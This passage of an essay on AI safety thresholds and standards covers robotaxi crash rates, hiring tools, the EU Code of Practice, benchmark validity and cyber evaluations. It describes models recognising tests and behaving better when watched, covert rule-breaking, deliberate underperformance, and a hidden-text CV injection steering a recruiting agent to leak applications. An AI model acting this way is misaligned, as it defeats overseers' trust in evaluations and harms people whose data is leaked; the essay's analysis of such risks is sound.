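| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | 64% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | 80% |

Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the reduction compared with human drivers is much larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is three times as high. A regulator that required "80% fewer injuries than human drivers" would pass the taxis in San Francisco and fail them in Los Angeles.

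The human rates are also estimates. Waymo has to report every contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, while people often don't call the police after a crash. The company raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

In July 2026, an outside study reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026),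 in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical because crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). The company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

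That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Their figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. The limit of 1.09 also covers all American roads, including motorways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. The data do show convincingly that these taxis injure fewer people on these streets than average drivers do. But this evidence came from carrying passengers, so authorities didn't have it when they had to decide whether to let the taxis start. When nobody knows the right threshold, the white paper similarly recommends releasing the system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

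### What makes a threshold possible

Eye screening and driverless taxis have four features that make it possible to set a threshold and test against it. The CV-screening tool has none of them to the same degree.

| | Eye screening | Driverless taxi | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Detect more than mild disease | Carry passengers without crashing | Find good applicants, which means something different for each job |
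| Known environment | Specified camera, trained staff, adults with diabetes | Streets in chosen cities | CVs in any layout, from applicants who learn what scores well |
| Observable harm | Specialists can examine the same eyes | Crashes leave injuries and reports | Nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done |
| Authority to set the limit | Medical device regulator | Vehicle regulators | Mostly the provider and the employer |

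Developers can create some of these conditions by narrowing what a system does, but a narrower system can miss other problems. In the eye trial, 11 people had a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, another cause of blindness. The software did not flag six of them because it was not designed to detect glaucoma, though an eye doctor might have noticed the feature. The recall of 87.2% is valid for the fixed task but does not measure how well the software detects other eye diseases.

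Besides legal power, an authority needs experts to have already agreed on what to measure. The FDA could discuss a target of 85% because doctors had already agreed on stages of the disease and on when patients need treatment. Without that agreement, the FDA would have had to define the property as well as the limit.

### Where the remedy runs out

Many of the AI Act's sensitive areas have no equivalent of the FDA. Labour inspectors and equality bodies can investigate an employer, and courts can rule on a rejected applicant's claim, but none of them normally approves hiring software or decides in advance how many good applicants it may miss. A sector committee could propose a threshold, but it would face the same doubts about its legitimacy as JTC 21, and its work would get less public scrutiny.

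A sector-by-sector approach would also require many standards. Gornet points out that the standards for each sector would need to cover all ten areas in the Commission's request, possibly for each type of technology. The Act's list of sensitive uses has eight headings, which makes 80 combinations, not counting toys, lifts or medical devices, and the Commission can add uses to the list. Some sectors would wait years for a standard, with no presumption of conformity in the meantime.

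These standards could also conflict. Gornet gives the example of a language model for proofreading, which schools, employers and courts might all use, so its provider could face a separate standard for each. If the provider also sold the model to score essays and job applications, a standard for schools might require it to deduct points for spelling mistakes. A standard for hiring might forbid this for jobs that involve no writing, because it disadvantages people who learned the language late. Both rules would be sensible, but the provider would need two versions of the model and two sets of tests.

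General standards can prevent some of these conflicts by defining terms once. But Gornet warns that if a general standard defines "accuracy" first, a later committee will find it very hard to depart from it, even if the definition does not suit the committee's sector.

The most serious difficulty for hiring and welfare is that people disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Different managers might judge new nurses by how quickly they work, what patients say about them or whether they stay in the job, and a CV tool could have an error rate of 10% by one measure and 40% by another. An employer could, at some expense, learn how applicants the tool would reject perform by interviewing and hiring a few applicants at random, whatever their scores, and following them for a year, but the managers would still disagree about which of them had done well. In welfare, officials may disagree about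 whether a wrongly completed form is fraud or a mistake, so even a full investigation of every applicant would not produce labels that everybody accepts.

A hiring standard could still set limits for narrower properties. It could require that a CV get the same score whether it is laid out in one column or two. It could also require that a stated career break not affect the score, if lawmakers, or employers' associations and trade unions, had first decided that such breaks should not count. These associations and unions already negotiate rules for many workplaces, so they may be better placed than a technical committee to make that decision.

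## General-purpose models and agents: testing without a fixed task

A CV-screening tool has one job, even if people disagree about what doing it well means. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can screen CVs, write rejection letters, translate contracts and repair payroll software. An agent is a system in which such a model works through many steps by itself, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending e-mails. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the people who test them cannot rely on most of the methods that work for a mole checker.

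### No single population of cases

A general-purpose model has no single application distribution from which to draw random test cases, because each use brings different cases. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of the letters it summarises and 20% of the tables it reads. Its error rate is 2.9% at a firm that sends it nine letters for every table, and 10.5% at a firm that sends it equal numbers of each. A third firm that wants the model to write software can't estimate its error rate from either figure.

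An average also hides rare requests that get dangerous answers. Suppose one prompt in a million gets an answer that would help someone build a weapon. A random sample of 2,995 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day would give that help about 1,000 times a day. Testers therefore write prompts designed to produce dangerous answers. These tests can show that a model is able to give such an answer, but not how often it will, because the prompts aren't a random sample.

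Even for a single task, the score can depend on the form of the prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small language model from Meta, changed by 76 percentage points. The gap may be much narrower for current models, but even a narrow gap can decide whether a model passes. If a model scores between 76% and 84% on ten reasonable versions of the prompt and the pass mark is 80%, a provider can choose a version that passes and a critic can choose one that fails. A standard would have to prescribe the versions or require reporting the average and range of scores over many of them.

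With an agent, the result also depends on its tools and surroundings. Suppose an applicant hides white text in a CV that tells a recruiting agent to forward all the other applications to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, it leaks the data if it can send e-mails, but not if it can only read files. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

Small errors can also add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 95% of the time. But an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do much better than this, so a tester has to run whole tasks.

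*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* suggests that providers publish a statement of which functions and interactions they have tested, which interactions they have not, and when they will test more. For systems that act through tools, it recommends logging every tool call with its settings and output. An employer could then at least see that the provider tested the recruiting agent without access to e-mail.

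### What benchmark scores measure

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. Without these, a reader may mistake a chance difference for progress. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another 84, the difference could easily be luck.

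The experts also found that many benchmarks are meant to measure qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that researchers define in different ways. A model might fail one mathematical word problem because it misread the story and solve another because it recognised the pattern. A tester can verify that the model scored 84%, but establishing whether the score measures reasoning requires validation, as does establishing whether agreement with a firm's recruiters measures the ability to find good staff.

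Scores can also be too high because the training data included some of the test questions, a problem called contamination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have leaked, and a model has memorised all 200 answers but can solve only 70% of the rest. It will score 76%. Anyone who knew how many questions had leaked could calculate the true 70%, but developers train models on so much text that outsiders rarely know that number.

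One way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write more than 1,000 problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. The best models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination doesn't explain all high scores.

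A new test can produce a much bigger gap for other reasons. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder. The 100% score does show that the old version could no longer measure improvement, since a more capable model would get the same score.

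### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not reflect emissions in normal driving.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because the text they learn from includes many tests and descriptions of tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro,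 a Google model, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The humans in the study achieved 0.92.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, found that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks that nobody is testing it.

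This problem differs from ordinary test error. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 1% of real tasks, and the limit is 0.1%. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have almost no chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a violation. But if it recognises 95% of the test tasks and always follows the rule in those, it will break the rule in only 0.05% of test tasks, and its chance of completing all 2,995 without a violation rises to 22%. If it recognises every test task, it will always pass.

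A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, but it can't correct this error. Three million tasks that the agent can recognise as tests would only give a very precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. The accuracy test assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases in use. For this agent they are not, even if the tester copied the tasks from real customers and fake e-mail addresses were the only difference the agent noticed.

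After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added emissions tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI is to replay tasks from real use in a copy of the original environment, and to monitor the model after release. Evaluators can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Reports should include how often such remarks appeared. In a new set of tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers need to know how often each model recognised the tests to interpret this comparison, because a model that recognises more of them can look better without behaving better in use.

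### The EU's Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the EU has the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in place of a harmonised standard. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Systemic risks arise from these models' exceptional capabilities and could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

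Signatories must look for such risks in each model and always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.

The Code names possible test methods, such as sets of questions, simulations, red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but does not prescribe any of them. It is stricter about quality, requiring results that are accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skills a likely attacker would have and the tools the model will have in use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance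 by deliberately doing badly. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most of these evaluations.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and they need access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must report its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can then check whether a "failed" attack really failed or a software bug caused the result.

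Each company that signs the Code sets its own thresholds by defining "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. The company also explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin that it considers appropriate. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the company may not go ahead with the model. One company could set a tier at the model completing a simulated attack in half of all attempts and another at the model completing it once, and both could follow the Code if they justified their choice.

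The Code is specific on some points. For protecting a model against theft, for example, it describes the outside attackers to plan for as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has no comparable figure for how much help a model may give an attacker.

The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. If both models score 100%, the new one meets this condition even if it is much more capable, because the benchmark cannot measure the difference. An honest company should still notice the problem, because the Code also requires that there be no other reasonable grounds to expect greater risk.

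### What signing the Code achieves

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces it, providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If the AI Office doubts that a signatory's tests were good enough, the signatory cannot rely on a legal presumption that they were.

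The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories can expect fewer requests for information, and the Commission may reduce a fine because a company kept its commitments. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

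Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). These powers give the Code some force, but the AI Office still has to judge each company mainly against criteria the company wrote.

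A harmonised standard for general-purpose models is not close. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk systems, and the main JTC 21 projects that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 did not include one for these models.

### ISO/IEC 42119

International committees are working on test methods in the ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Testing of AI*. Part 2 (ISO, 2025), published in November 2025, adapts an existing series on software testing to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and then choose suitable tests. The table of contents includes tests of data quality and of models, and measures of coverage, meaning how much of a system the tests have exercised. For ordinary software, coverage might be the share of program lines that ran during the tests. There is no comparable list of everything a language model can do, so a tester cannot say that the tests covered 90% of its abilities.

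Two further parts are more relevant to language models. According to its scope, Part 7 gives guidance on red-teaming for any kind of AI technology, covering terminology, planning and ways of attacking a system. Part 8 deals with systems that answer a written prompt with text. According to ISO, it will contain requirements and guidance on assessing the quality of these systems, including safety, and on analysing and documenting the results. A working group has prepared a draft.

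These documents could make reports from different laboratories comparable, which would be a large improvement. Nothing in their published scopes suggests they will set limits on what a model may do. Part 8 covers only text input and output, so an assessor would need other methods for an agent that, for example, reads a CV and sends an e-mail.

### Zero Energy

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks and, unlike them, has no deliberately planted weaknesses.

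The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into this network without human help in every run they completed. The figures in the table are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
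| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to state with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network more than 77% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one. The conditions also favoured the models. The institute switched off their safeguards, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results do not describe the public versions. No security team was watching the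 network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

A pass-or-fail test can make progress look more sudden than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks at several levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a task at the highest level. This is still fast progress, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve some of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra still failed many of them.

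Standards take much longer. The proposal for Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 was under consideration in June 2025, and the document is still a draft. The Commission first asked for the AI Act's standards in 2023, and the first one reached the Official Journal in October 2026. The Code of Practice took just over nine months from the first meeting to publication, which is still longer than the time between the first success on the weak network and the first on the hardened one.

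Suppose a committee had decided in April to classify a model as dangerous if it could complete The Last Ones. By the time the committee had a draft, the test would no longer have separated the strongest models from much weaker ones. If it had chosen Zero Energy instead, it would have started with a test that no model had passed, and within weeks two models would have been passing it every time.

### Methods first or limits now

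Evaluation methods stay useful for longer than pass marks. The rule that a tester must report every run, for example, was as useful for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a good reason to standardise how people run and report evaluations before standardising the results a model must achieve. Zero Energy shows which details such a standard would need to cover.

| Detail to report | Why it matters |
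|---|---|
| Safeguards on or off | A public version may refuse to attack |
| Defenders | A security team might notice and stop the attack |
| Time limit | With a limit of 15 hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have counted as failures |
| Unfinished runs | "11 of 11" leaves out any run that stopped early |
| Tools and prompts | Better ones could bring out abilities that a first attempt misses |
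| Signs of test recognition | The model may behave differently against a real company |

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* also proposes requiring providers to supply a packaged test environment that others can run. It recommends collections of simulated threats that testers renew regularly. A standard could set the rules for renewing such a collection and leave its contents to a body that can update them every few months.

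Comparable results would give an authority a better basis for setting a limit. A limit based on a poor measurement can do harm, because companies will train for the test, and a model that can recognise the test may pass by underperforming. A limit on capability alone could also block a model that helps defenders find flaws in their own networks. Much of the risk depends on the safeguards around the model and on who can use it.

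But there is also a strong case for binding limits now. Under the Code, the company that profits from releasing a model also decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model, and the institute's results support that rating. The rating and the safeguards may both be right, but the public had no part in deciding what a company may do with a model at that level. Some harms on the Code's list, such as a biological attack, would be irreversible. If governments wait until researchers agree on how to measure these risks, companies may release several more generations of models in the meantime.

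Some limits also don't require a precise measurement. The difference between no successes and twelve out of twelve is clear without a standard for statistical reporting. For example, if a model can break into a hardened network without help, a law could prohibit the company from giving the public access until outside evaluators have tried and failed to get around the model's safeguards. Their failure would not prove that the safeguards are secure, for the same reason that a failed attack on a mole checker proves little, but it would be better evidence than the company's own assurance. The law could also require new tests after each update.

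The two approaches are compatible if different bodies are responsible for them. Standards committees can work on methods for the many ordinary uses of these models, where mistakes are usually reversible and buyers can compare products. For the few risks that could kill many people, lawmakers or the Commission would have to set provisional limits, since they have the authority to do so and a technical committee does not. Such limits should expire after about a year unless renewed, because otherwise companies might still be proving in 2028 that their models cannot break into a network designed in 2026.
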